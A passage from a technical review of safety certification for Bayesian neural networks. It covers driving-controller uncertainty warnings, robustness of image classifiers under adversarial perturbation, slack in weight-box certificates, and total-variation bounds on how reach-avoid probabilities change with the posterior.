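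Uncertainty improves safety only if the controller acts on it. In another test, Michelmore and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead and added a warning system that measures how much of the posterior agrees with the chosen steering angle. Below 70% agreement, the car slows down and alerts the operator, and below 60% it brakes and hands over control. The car also slows down if agreement is high but another measure of disagreement, the mutual information between the weights and the prediction, exceeds 0.45. In unfamiliar conditions, the warning system raised the VI controller's safety from 0.00 to 0.90. In familiar conditions, safety was 1.00 and the car never handed over control.

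A wide posterior could be useful in such a system because it triggers more warnings, but too many warnings would leave the car unable to drive itself. As the paper describes them, the roundabout scores measure only steering.

### Image classifiers under perturbation

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimated how likely an image classifier is to keep its output stable when someone alters the image slightly. They drew weight vectors from the posterior and treated each one as an ordinary network. A verification program then found the most extreme outputs that network could produce under the permitted changes to the image. The network passed if its class probabilities never moved by more than a tolerance $\delta$. The robustness probability is the share of the posterior that passes.

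No outside truth enters this calculation, since the correct label plays no part. A classifier can therefore score well by being reliably wrong.

Cardelli and colleagues set $\theta = \gamma = 0.075$, so each estimate has at least a 92.5% chance of being within 0.075 of the true probability. The formula used for the driving tests would require 292 weight samples. To save computation, they updated a 95% confidence interval for the probability after every sample and stopped early when the interval allowed it. Results vary less from sample to sample when the probability is near 0 or 1, so at most 171 samples are enough when the interval lies below 0.1, and at most 181 when above 0.9.

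The first test used networks with 512 hidden units that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. As the permitted change to the image grew, or the tolerance shrank, the robustness probability fell gradually under HMC and VI, and it changed more under HMC. Under MCD it dropped abruptly from 1 to 0, as though the network had no uncertainty. The detailed profiles cover only two images, with changes confined to a small patch of each, but MCD's values also clustered near 0 and 1 in a later test on 50 digits.

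MCD's output can vary little between dropout masks, even though its dropout rate was 0.5, because a wide layer averages out much of the variation in its units. At that rate, a single unit's standard deviation is as large as its mean, but if 512 units contribute equally and in the same direction, the relative spread of their sum is only $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 4%. Suppose a perturbation moves the output by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 4% of that. The share of dropout masks that pass then rises from about 1% to 99% as the tolerance goes from 0.18 to 0.22. With a standard deviation of 0.1, as a wider posterior might give, the share rises only from 42% to 58%.

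The training procedures also differed. HMC and VI had matching priors, but Cardelli and colleagues chose MCD's dropout rate by grid search to maximize test accuracy, which does not ensure a sensible posterior width. HMC took five integration steps of size 0.01 per sample, and its digit classifier was only about 87% accurate. HMC's gradual profile could therefore partly reflect a poor fit, since sampled networks that disagree about many images will also disagree about whether a perturbation matters.

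The methods' ranking depended on the strength of the perturbation. In tests on all ten digits, Cardelli and colleagues replaced the verification program with attacks that follow the network's gradient to find a damaging change. MCD resisted weak attacks well but lost its advantage against strong ones, where HMC did better. On a two-class set of German traffic signs, HMC was the most robust in all tests, though it was sometimes less accurate than the other two methods.

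### Attacks that were too weak

Other work went further and concluded that Bayesian neural networks are inherently resistant to attacks. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), by Bortolussi and colleagues, found that HMC networks became more robust as they became more accurate, while ordinary networks became less robust. This paper and an earlier one from the same group reported that HMC networks still classified 97.0% of digits correctly under a strong attack.

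Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind four such papers and found errors that had weakened the attacks or spoiled the comparisons. Here the truth is the correct label, and the measure is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered. The attacker follows the gradient of the loss, so anything that hides the gradient makes a network look robust. Three errors affected the HMC result:

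- The code converted the network's outputs into probabilities twice. For ten classes, the second conversion turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.23, which makes the classes look more alike and weakens the attack.
- It averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' losses, when it should have taken the gradient of the loss of their average prediction, which is what the classifier uses.
- Very large outputs caused numerical overflow, so many gradients were exactly zero and the attack had no direction to follow.

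After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, the HMC network's accuracy under attack fell from 97.0% to 2.19%, and the VI network's fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. They do not dispute the theoretical argument for robustness in the infinite-data limit, but the argument does not appear to apply to the networks that people train.

They also trained new networks and tested whether predictive uncertainty could at least identify attacked images. Half of the test images were clean and half were attacked. The detector rejected the most uncertain images first. Its score is the average accuracy on the remaining images as the rejection rate rises from 0 to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5, a random one 50, and one that rejects the clean images first 12.5. The table shows the results for handwritten digits.

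| Method | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, attacked (%) | Detection score, attack on accuracy | Detection score, attack on accuracy and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 0.6 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Mean-field VI | 99.2 | 0.6 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MCD | 99.4 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 | 1.1 | – | – |

No inference method protected accuracy, but detection depended on the method. HMC was well ahead, and VI and MCD swapped places between the two attacks. Feng and colleagues describe every method as failing at detection, but HMC scored above a random detector on digits. On pictures of clothing it scored below one, at 47.7 and 41.3.

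HMC's lead may not come entirely from better inference. To save memory, Feng and colleagues trained the HMC network on only 10,000 digits, and a smaller dataset widens a posterior by itself. They also report that network's accuracy as around 96% in the appendix but 99.3% in the main results. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains its networks with VI and includes the stronger attack, which targets uncertainty as well as accuracy, among its tests.

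These corrections cast doubt on only some of the older comparisons. The driving scores are unaffected because they involve no gradient attacks. Cardelli and colleagues' results for ones and sevens are also unaffected, because they rely on a verification program that bounds the output over every permitted change. Their results for all ten digits and for traffic signs are less certain. Cardelli and colleagues attacked each sampled network separately, so the averaging error does not apply, but Feng and colleagues did not re-examine that code for the other errors. Even a correctly implemented attack can miss a damaging change, so surviving it does not prove robustness.

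### The ranking does not carry over

A dynamics certificate and the robustness probability are both averages over the posterior, so we can expect both to change with the inference method. Strictly, these studies show that safety estimates depend on the method together with its settings, since none of them kept the prior, the data and the quality of training all the same.

The order of the methods, however, changed between tasks. HMC had the lower certificate on the sliding puck with ordinarily trained controllers, but the higher one on an aircraft collision-avoidance task in *Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2023), a preprint by Wicker and others. In that task, the BNN recommends a turn when another aircraft approaches, and the recommendations in the dataset are treated as correct. The certificate is a lower bound on the average probability that the network gives to the correct recommendation,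 for every input in a small region. It does not depend on attacks, so the errors that Feng and colleagues found cannot explain the result. However, the prior variance was 2.5 for HMC and 0.5 for VI, so the inference method may not be the only cause of the difference.

Even without such confounding, either order is possible. For example, suppose a classifier separates two classes at a boundary on a line. The boundary's position has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 under a narrow posterior and 0.4 under a wide one. An attacker can move the input up to 0.1 towards or across the boundary. The table gives the average probability of the correct class after the worst such move.

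| Input's distance from the mean boundary | Narrow posterior | Wide posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | Nearly 1 | 0.84 |

The wide posterior is more robust near the boundary and less robust far from it. The same two posteriors can therefore rank differently overall, depending on where the test inputs lie.

The same can happen in a dynamics model. In the earlier one-step example, the weights from 0.8 to 1.2 were safe. If the posterior's mean is 0.5, the average prediction misses the goal. A standard deviation of 0.1 then puts 0.1% of the mass on the safe weights, while a standard deviation of 0.2 puts 6.7% there. But engineers mostly certify controllers that they expect to work. In those cases the average prediction reaches the goal, and a wider posterior usually lowers the certificate.

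The driving scores are even less informative about how the methods rank on dynamics certificates. A posterior over a controller's weights changes what the car does, whereas a posterior over a dynamics model changes only the prediction of what the plant will do, unless someone uses the model to design the controller. The roundabout test does not measure prediction, so a method that steers badly in it may still predict well.

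## How much of the gap comes from the bound and not the posterior?

Two closed-loop certificates can differ because the proof method loses more probability under one posterior than under the other. Write $K$ for the certified bound, $P$ for the model's reach-avoid probability and $s = P - K$ for the slack. For two posteriors,

$$K_1 - K_2 = (P_1 - P_2) - (s_1 - s_2).$$

The first bracket is the difference in predicted risk and the second is the difference in slack, so a higher certificate can come from either. In the one-step example, the narrow posterior's certificate was higher by 0.269. Predicted risk accounted for 0.140 of that and slack for 0.129.

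The identity also holds for averages over cells. On the puck, the learned policies had average lower bounds of 0.399 under "VI" (actually SWAG) and 0.212 under HMC. The average reach-avoid probability is therefore between 0.399 and 1 for the SWAG model and between 0.212 and 1 for the HMC model. The SWAG probability minus the HMC probability could be anywhere from −0.601 to 0.788, so the HMC model may predict less risk than the SWAG model.

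### Noise and cells

Some slack arises under any posterior. For example, the noise cutoff multiplies the puck's bound by about 0.96 at every step, which comes to 0.67 over ten steps and 0.37 over 25. A state ten steps from the goal therefore cannot get a certificate above 0.67, even if success from there is certain under the model. Keeping 99.9% of the noise in each coordinate, instead of 99%, would raise this limit to 0.96, but the cutoff would grow from 2.6 to 3.3 standard deviations of the noise, making each predicted region a little larger.

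The method also assumes the worst state in each cell at every step. Wicker and colleagues used cells 0.02 wide in each position coordinate and 0.08 wide in each velocity coordinate. In one step the position changes by 0.35 times the velocity, so the range of velocities within a cell spreads the next position over 0.028. Adding the cell's own width gives a range of 0.048, which overlaps at least three cells along each position axis even with no uncertainty about the weights. Halving every side of the cells would reduce this loss, but in four dimensions it would require 16 times as many cells.

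These losses may differ between two posteriors. A wide posterior spreads its predictions over more cells, so it is more likely to include one with a low value. It also tends to lose more through the target values.

### Covering a Gaussian with boxes

The form of the posterior matters most when the method has to integrate it. A Gaussian covers the whole weight space, and the method can count only the part that it has covered with verified boxes. The puck network has 554 weights and biases. If the weights are independent, a box that extends $\lambda$ standard deviations on each side of every mean holds

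$$\Pr(|z|\le\lambda)^{554}$$

of the mass, where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The algorithm centres its boxes on random draws instead of on the mean, and those boxes hold much less.

| Margin on each side of every weight | Mass, box centred on the mean | Average mass, box centred on a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 22% | 0.0000005% |
| 4 standard deviations | 97% | 7% |
| 5 standard deviations | Nearly 100% | 80% |

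Drawing more boxes does not help much when each one is this small. At three standard deviations, 500 boxes centred on draws would together hold only a few millionths of the posterior mass. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that the mass of a box with a fixed margin shrinks exponentially with the number of weights, so covering the posterior would take exponentially many boxes.

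Larger boxes contain more posterior mass but are harder to verify. Interval arithmetic allows for every weight in the box taking its worst value at once, which almost never happens in a random draw. Suppose only the 50 output weights are uncertain, they are independent with equal standard deviations, and all hidden units have the same output. If the prediction has a standard deviation of $d$, a box with a margin of $\lambda$ standard deviations around each weight's mean gives an output interval of $\pm\sqrt{50}\,\lambda d$. With a margin of four, the interval extends about 28 standard deviations of the prediction on each side.

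Now let a step succeed if the prediction lands within 0.3 of its mean, and ignore process noise.

| | Narrow posterior | Wide posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the prediction | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Largest margin that passes | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Mass of that box | 0.999 | 0.178 |
| True probability of success | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

Both models are practically certain to succeed, since 0.3 is at least 15 standard deviations from the mean. Yet with one box each, the narrow posterior gets a certificate of 0.999 and the wide one gets 0.178, a difference due entirely to slack in the bound. More boxes would raise the lower certificate, but the search has to find and verify them.

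### Checking a list of networks

An HMC posterior is a list of networks, and the method can check them one by one. With the weights fixed, only the state, the action and the noise vary within intervals. The integral over the posterior becomes the share of networks that pass. In the last example, almost every network drawn from either posterior would pass, and both certificates would be close to 1.

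This difference in form should favour HMC. If the SWAG certificate on the puck lost probability because boxes covered its posterior poorly, and the HMC certificate lost less in other ways, then the predicted risks differed by more than the reported gap of 0.187. But the HMC certificate may have lost more through the cells and the target values because its posterior is wider, so the correction could go in either direction.

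The SWAG certificate may also have avoided the covering problem. In their paper on single predictions, Wicker and colleagues say that the draws used for Monte Carlo integration, which both SWAG and HMC need, can also serve as the centres of the boxes. Every accepted box then contains at least its own centre, so the estimate is at least the share of draws whose boxes are accepted, however little mass those boxes hold. The certificate would then apply to a finite list of networks drawn from the Gaussian. It is unclear whether the puck experiment reused the draws in this way.

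The sampling error from a list of sampled networks can be small. If 400 of 500 independent networks pass a check, the standard error of the share that pass is 0.018. If all 500 pass, up to 0.6% of the distribution could still fail, at 95% confidence. These figures apply to only one check, because a closed-loop certificate also uses the same networks to determine the next-step values, so the networks can't independently test those values at earlier steps.

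Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, build the sampling error into the guarantee. Their method works with HMC, VI or MCD, because it only needs draws from the posterior. It samples inputs and weights, computes the outputs and encloses them in a region with flat faces. With confidence $1-\beta$, the region misses at most a share $\epsilon$ of the output distribution if the number of independent samples satisfies

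$$N \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln\frac1\beta + n + L\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs and $L$ the number of faces. For four outputs and a box with eight faces, 2,373 samples give $\epsilon = 0.01$ at 95% confidence, while 500 samples give only 0.047.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the average over a worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst quarter. For four outputs, the main part of the error in this bound shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. The error margin for the worst quarter is four times the margin for the overall average. The method treats every kind of posterior the same way, but because it draws inputs at random, it does not cover the worst state in a cell and cannot directly replace the check inside a closed-loop certificate.

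### How much slack can more samples remove?

A separate experiment by Wicker and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the slack. They trained dynamics models with one, two and three hidden layers of 12 units each and used each model to certify a learned policy on half of the v1 state space. They kept the numbers of training episodes, cells and posterior samples the same. The models had roughly equal losses, and the policies looked similar.

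| Hidden layers | Weights and biases | Average certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 0.811 |
| 2 | 292 | 0.763 |
| 3 | 448 | 0.621 |
| 3, with more posterior samples in the certification | 448 | 0.867 |

The fall from 0.811 to 0.621 seems to come from added depth, and Wicker and colleagues attribute it to looser bounds in deeper networks. Deeper networks also have more weights, so a box of a given width around the mean holds less of the posterior mass. If the weights were independent Gaussians, a box extending three standard deviations on each side of the mean would hold 69% of the mass with one layer, 45% with two and 30% with three.

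Certifying the three-layer model again with more samples raised its average bound by 0.246. The bounds for many cells rose from zero to above 0.6, and the computation took 1.5 times as long. According to Wicker and colleagues, only the certification changed, so the whole increase came from reducing slack. The increase is larger than the 0.187 gap between the two inference methods on the puck.

The extra samples also moved the three-layer model from the lowest bound to the highest. The other two models did not get extra samples, so this does not show that the three-layer model is the safest. A comparison between inference methods could go wrong in the same way if the default number of samples suits one posterior better than the other.

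The puck comparison used a wider network and the full state space, so its bounds may have been looser or tighter than those in the depth experiment. Wicker and colleagues do not specify the inference method for that experiment. Still, if 1.5 times the computation can move an average bound by a quarter, the gap of 0.187 is not by itself strong evidence of a difference in predicted risk.

### Tighter methods

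Batten and colleagues reduce slack by adjusting the size of each box. Pure iterative expansion (PIE) starts with a small box around a drawn weight vector, enlarges it step by step until verification fails, and keeps the last box that passed. Gradient-guided iterative expansion (GIE) also uses the network's gradient to extend the box further in directions that make the output safer or leave it unchanged, such as along the weights leading into a ReLU that is switched off.

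They tested these methods on image classifiers with Gaussian posteriors. The certified quantity is a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior classifies an image correctly under every permitted change to it. All three methods had the same number of verification calls per image, and they tuned the size of the fixed boxes by grid search.

| Network | Fixed boxes (%) | PIE (%) | GIE (%) |
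|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer of 128 units | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Digits, 1 layer of 512 units | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 50 units | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Colour photos, convolutional network | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

For the network with one layer of 128 units, the bound more than doubled without any change to the posterior. Computing the gradients added at most 3.3% to the running time. For most networks, a gap remained between the bounds and estimates from checking 50 sampled networks individually. PIE works with any posterior, but GIE requires a continuous one, so it can't be used with a list of HMC samples.

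While running the comparison, Batten and colleagues found an error in the code for the original weight-box method. For each weight, the code added the probabilities of the intervals from all the boxes, then multiplied the sums across weights. It should have multiplied within each box and then added the results. For example, there might be two weights and two boxes that do not overlap in either weight, with each interval holding half of its weight's probability. The boxes together hold $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, but the code would give $(0.5+0.5)\times(0.5+0.5) = 1$.

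The error inflates the published bounds for single predictions. Wicker and colleagues reported a bound within 5% of a sampled estimate for a network with two layers of 512 units. With the corrected code, the fixed-box method certified an average of 22.0% for that network. Batten and colleagues did not examine the separate code for closed-loop certificates. If that code has the same error, the puck's certificate under SWAG could be too high, but the error would not affect counting the networks in an HMC list.

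*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) computes upper and lower bounds on a BNN's average output over a region of inputs without using weight boxes. It works backwards from the last layer, as a reach-avoid certificate works backwards from the deadline. At each layer it averages over the Gaussian weights, using the exact formula for the mean of a ReLU with Gaussian input, and then encloses the result between piecewise linear functions. Averaging avoids the assumption that all the weights take their worst values together.

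An earlier method cuts off each weight's distribution at a fixed number of standard deviations and considers the worst combination of the remaining values. On data from a simulated robot arm, the newer method's upper and lower bounds were 0.044 apart for a network with one layer of 64 units, while the earlier method's were 0.3 apart with a cutoff of three standard deviations. For two layers of 128 units, the distances were 0.240 and 421. With that cutoff, the earlier method covers only 0.1% of the posterior of a network with two layers of 48 units, so its bounds do not hold for the full posterior even though they are wider.

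In the experiments, slack also grew with posterior variance. On a noisy sine wave, the earlier method bounded a one-layer network's output between −7.07 and 9.31, and a two-layer network's output between −0.65 and 1.54. Adams and colleagues attribute the wider interval to the one-layer network's higher posterior variance.

BNN-DP is mainly for Gaussian VI, but Adams and colleagues explain how to extend it to HMC and MCD by treating the posterior as a finite group of networks. It bounds an average output, not a reach-avoid probability. In principle it could bound the average next-step value instead, because its recursion holds for other functions of the output, but Adams and colleagues did not test this.

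### What would a fair comparison need?

The bounds would still differ in slack if both posteriors used the same dataset and policy. The comparison should also use the same cells, noise cutoff, target values and number of verification calls for each posterior. An equal number of calls does not guarantee equal slack, because checking a list of 500 networks takes 500 calls per cell and step, while covering a Gaussian may take far more. It would be better to report the bound at several call budgets and see where it levels off. A simple control is to draw 500 networks from the Gaussian and certify them as a list, exactly as for HMC.

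An upper bound on each model's reach-avoid probability would limit the slack directly. The backward recursion can produce one by counting the weights that are certain to fail and treating everything else as a success. If $U$ is the upper bound, then

$$K_1 - U_2 \;\le\; P_1 - P_2 \;\le\; U_1 - K_2.$$

In the one-step example, weights below 0.6 or above 1.4 miss the goal from every state in the cell. This gives an upper bound of nearly 1 for the narrow posterior and 0.955 for the wide one. The narrow posterior's lower bound is 0.945, so the two intervals overlap, and the bounds do not prove that its model is more likely to succeed. Halving the cell to the range 0 to 0.05 raises the narrow posterior's lower bound to 0.961 and reduces the wide posterior's upper bound to 0.938. The narrow model's probability of success is then provably higher by at least 0.023. Batten and colleagues note that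 later work by Wicker and others computes upper bounds for single predictions.

Simulation would be a quicker way to answer this, though it wouldn't be a proof. It would involve running the policy on the BNN itself under each posterior, redrawing the weights at every step and starting from states spread evenly over the certified cells. With 4,612 independent runs per model, each estimate is within 0.02 of the model's average reach-avoid probability with 95% confidence. If the estimates for the puck were about 0.80 for both models, the whole gap of 0.187 would be slack in the bound. If they were about 0.80 for SWAG and 0.61 for HMC, the slack would be about equal and the gap would come from predicted risk.

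## How much can a reach probability move when the posterior changes?

Even if an engineer could compute each model's reach-avoid probability exactly, without slack, two posteriors fitted to the same data would give different probabilities. The difference can be bounded in terms of a distance between the two models' predictive distributions.

The most convenient one is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. For distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$ with densities $p_1$ and $p_2$,

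$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2) = \sup_A |P_1(A)-P_2(A)| = \tfrac12\int |p_1(x)-p_2(x)|\,dx.$$

The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If a function only takes values between 0 and 1, its averages under $P_1$ and $P_2$ differ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)$.

### A bound over N steps

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ now be the predictive distributions of two models under the same policy, and let $V^1_k$ and $V^2_k$ be their values in the backward recursion. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two predictions over all safe states and all time steps. Then

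$$|V^1_k(x)-V^2_k(x)| \le (N-k)\,\delta .$$

The proof is by induction, working back from the deadline. At step $N$ both values are 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere, so they agree. They also agree at every earlier step for states that are in the goal or unsafe. For a safe state, adding and subtracting the same integral gives

$$V^1_k(x)-V^2_k(x) = \int V^1_{k+1}\,(p_1-p_2)\,d\bar x \;+\; \int \big(V^1_{k+1}-V^2_{k+1}\big)\,p_2\,d\bar x .$$

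The first integral is at most $\delta$ in size because $V^1_{k+1}$ lies between 0 and 1. The second is an average of differences of at most $(N-k-1)\delta$ each. Their sum is at most $(N-k)\delta$, so at $k=0$ the two reach-avoid probabilities differ by at most $N\delta$.

A slightly better limit is $1-(1-\delta)^N$, which *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves for any property that depends on a fixed number of steps. With $\delta=0.01$ and 50 steps, this limit is 0.395, compared with 0.5 for $N\delta$. The paper also gives an example that attains the limit, in which one system never fails and the other fails with probability $\delta$ at every step. Any theorem that improves on it must therefore use more information about the controller or the layout.

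In reinforcement learning, the same argument is called the simulation lemma. The original version bounds the error in a policy's total reward, with later rewards discounted. Lobel and Parr (2024) derive a tighter bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is at most 100. For a model with the correct rewards and a one-step distance of 0.01 from the truth, the original lemma bounds the error at 99, and their version bounds it at 49.7. The original recursion assumes that the model misplaces another 1% of the probability at every step, even after all of it has been misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two state distributions still overlap. A reach-avoid probability is the total reward when the only reward is 1 on entering the goal. Since that total never exceeds 1, the error grows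 with $N$, whereas it can grow with $N^2$ when every step gives a reward.

Taking the largest distance over all safe states can be too pessimistic, because the controller may rarely visit the worst one. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma with the average distance over the states that the policy visits in the model. Unrolling the recursion above gives a similar result for reach-avoid probabilities, which differ by at most the sum of the expected one-step distances along trajectories from either model. Suppose two models are 0.5 apart in a gap in the data and agree everywhere else, and a trajectory has a 2% chance of being in the gap at any given step. Over ten steps, the average version gives a bound of 0.1, while the worst-case bound is 5, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

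### From weights to predictions

The data-processing inequality says that applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the total variation distance between them. The next state is a function of the weights and the noise, so the predictive distributions are at most as far apart as the weight posteriors. Pinsker's inequality then connects this distance to the KL divergence that variational inference minimises:

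$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P_2)} .$$

*The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* (Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad, 2018) reviews both inequalities. Combined with the induction, these inequalities bound the difference in reach-avoid probability by $N\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the weights are drawn once per trajectory, the distance between the weight posteriors bounds the difference without the factor $N$.

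This chain is too weak for most purposes. For the two thrusters, the divergence from the mean-field posterior to the exact one is 0.83, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the one-step difference by 0.64. The actual differences were 0.30 for the forward manoeuvre and 0.08 for the opposed one. Once the divergence reaches 2, the bound reaches 1 and no longer excludes any difference. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 over ten steps would require a divergence of 0.0002.

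Distances between weight posteriors also grow with the number of weights. For example, if two mean-field posteriors for the puck network's 554 weights and biases have equal means but standard deviations that differ by 10%, the full posteriors are 0.89 apart, even though the two distributions for any single weight are only 0.05 apart. A list of HMC samples is at distance 1 from every Gaussian, because the listed weight vectors have probability 1 under the list and 0 under the Gaussian. Comparing the predictions makes more sense, because process noise gives both models continuous predictive distributions, which may be close even when the weight posteriors do not overlap.

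Even then, the bound soon becomes useless. Two Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations in a ratio of 2 have a total variation distance of 0.32, so $N\delta$ exceeds 1 from the fourth step on. The sharper limit stays below 1 but reaches 0.98 after ten steps. If the puck's two predictive distributions were Gaussians with equal means, the reported variance ratios of 5 to 10 would give a distance of 0.37 to 0.50 at each step.

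The bound is useful when a model is very accurate. *RECREG* (2026), a method that blocks unsafe actions during reinforcement learning, checks safety several steps ahead with a learned model. To limit the error of the whole check, it requires the one-step error to be at most the tolerance divided by the number of steps, which is 0.001 for a tolerance of 0.05 over 50 steps. Two Gaussians with equal means are that close only if their standard deviations agree to within about 0.2%. The inference methods in the earlier comparisons were not nearly this close.

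### Ten steps down a corridor

A loose bound does not show that the true change is small. Suppose a puck must travel down a corridor for ten steps without touching either wall. At each step the controller observes the puck's sideways position and aims for the centre line, but the puck lands a random distance from that line. According to the model, this error is Gaussian, and each wall is three standard deviations from the centre.

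The model's probability of staying inside is 0.9973 for one step and $0.9973^{10} = 0.973$ for ten. If the true spread is twice as large, the walls are only 1.5 standard deviations away, and the probability is 0.866 for one step and $0.866^{10} = 0.238$ for ten. The difference between the two cases is therefore 0.13 over one step and 0.735 over ten.

| Distance from centre to wall, in the model's standard deviations | Ten-step safety, according to the model | Ten-step safety, spread twice as large |
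|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.628 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.238 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| 5 | Nearly 1 | 0.883 |

The discrepancy is hard to detect from the model's own probability. Moving the walls from three to four standard deviations raises that probability by only 0.026, but raises the probability under the wider spread by 0.39. The discrepancy grows in longer runs. Over 50 steps with the walls at three standard deviations, the probability is 0.874 under the model and 0.0008 under the wider spread.

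The calculation assumes a new, independent error at every step, as in the model that Wicker and colleagues certify. If the weights stayed fixed along a trajectory and caused the same sideways error each time, a puck that survived the first step would survive all ten, and the two ten-step probabilities would be 0.997 and 0.866.

### How process noise dilutes the effect

In the corridor, the whole predictive spread was wrong by a factor of 2. A wrong posterior changes only the epistemic standard deviation $s$, while the predictive standard deviation, $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, also includes the process noise $\sigma$.

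Suppose the approximate posterior gives $s=1$, the exact posterior gives $s=2$, and the walls stay at three predictive standard deviations of the approximate model. Under that model, the probability of staying safe for ten steps is then 0.973 at every noise level.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Ratio of predictive standard deviations | One-step total variation distance | Ten-step safety under the exact posterior |
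|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 0.238 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.22 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.11 | 0.836 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.03 | 0.956 |

When the noise is five times the epistemic uncertainty, halving the epistemic uncertainty hardly changes the reach probability. The choice of inference method therefore matters most for precise machines with little data, where most of the predictive spread comes from uncertainty about the weights. Noise has a similar effect in *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (2024), which approximates the distribution of a future state by a mixture of Gaussians. The approximation's total variation error grows at most linearly with time, and the bound on this error becomes more sensitive to local changes in the dynamics as the noise shrinks.

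The dilution also depends on the model having the right noise level. If training sets $\sigma$ too high, two posteriors will give similar reach probabilities because of the overestimated noise.

### Small divergences with large errors

A small KL divergence does not guarantee accurate means or variances. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, prove this with one-dimensional examples. In one, the approximation is a standard Gaussian and the exact posterior is a t-distribution, which has a similar shape in the middle but heavier tails. As the degrees of freedom fall towards two, the exact variance grows without limit, yet the divergence from the Gaussian to the t-distribution stays below 0.12. The tails barely affect the divergence because the Gaussian has almost no mass there. In another example, the error in the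 mean can be made to exceed any chosen multiple of the exact standard deviation while the divergence stays below 0.9.

A reach probability is less sensitive to changes in the posterior than a variance is, because a trajectory that leaves the safe region counts as one failure however far it goes. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.12 can change a one-step probability by at most 0.245. Over many steps, though, differences in the tails compound. If the puck's sideways error has a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom instead of a standard Gaussian, its chance of staying within three units falls from 0.997 to 0.905 at each step, and its chance of staying within them for all ten steps falls from 0.973 to 0.367.

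A divergence of 0.12 is also very small in practice. Huggins and colleagues cite reported values from about 1 to nearly 500. Even doubling the spread in the corridor gives a divergence of only 0.32.

They recommend the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the KL divergence, it depends on the units of measurement, as means and standard deviations do. If the 2-Wasserstein distance, which uses the root-mean-square distance moved, is at most $\varepsilon$, then the means differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and so do the corresponding standard deviations.

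Small movements of probability mass can still change a reach probability completely. If one model puts the puck just inside the goal and the other just outside, the Wasserstein distance is tiny, but the probabilities are 1 and 0. Process noise removes this problem by blurring the edge. Suppose the distributions of the two networks' outputs, before adding noise, are within $\varepsilon$ of each other at every safe state. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate then leaves the predictive distributions at most $\varepsilon/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ apart in total variation, and the $N$-step result becomes

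$$|V^1_0(x)-V^2_0(x)| \le \frac{N\varepsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

This bound also works for comparing an HMC list with a Gaussian, but it is still loose. In the last row of the noise table, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 5, so the bound over ten steps is 0.80, while the actual change is 0.017.

Using the bound would also require a limit on $\varepsilon$ that can be computed without the exact posterior. Huggins and colleagues obtain one for weight posteriors from the ELBO and a second objective that bounds $\log p(\mathcal D)$ from above. They tested it on a standard ten-parameter model of a treatment's effect at eight schools, using HMC as the reference. For a reasonably good approximation, the limit on the Wasserstein distance was 15, while the actual error in the means was 0.14. The limit grows exponentially with a divergence between the exact and approximate posteriors, so it would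 probably be far looser for a network with hundreds of weights.

The diagnostic $\hat k$ takes less computation, but it missed an important error. It measures how well reweighting an approximation's samples could correct the approximation, and values below 0.5 are supposed to indicate a good one. On a regression with two strongly correlated coefficients, a mean-field approximation scored 0.34 even though it had lost the correlation. The mean-field posterior for the two thrusters was also misleading because it had lost a correlation.

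### When a narrower posterior lowers the probability

None of these bounds shows which model gives the higher probability. In the corridor, the overconfident model was also more optimistic because the controller was aiming at a safe place.

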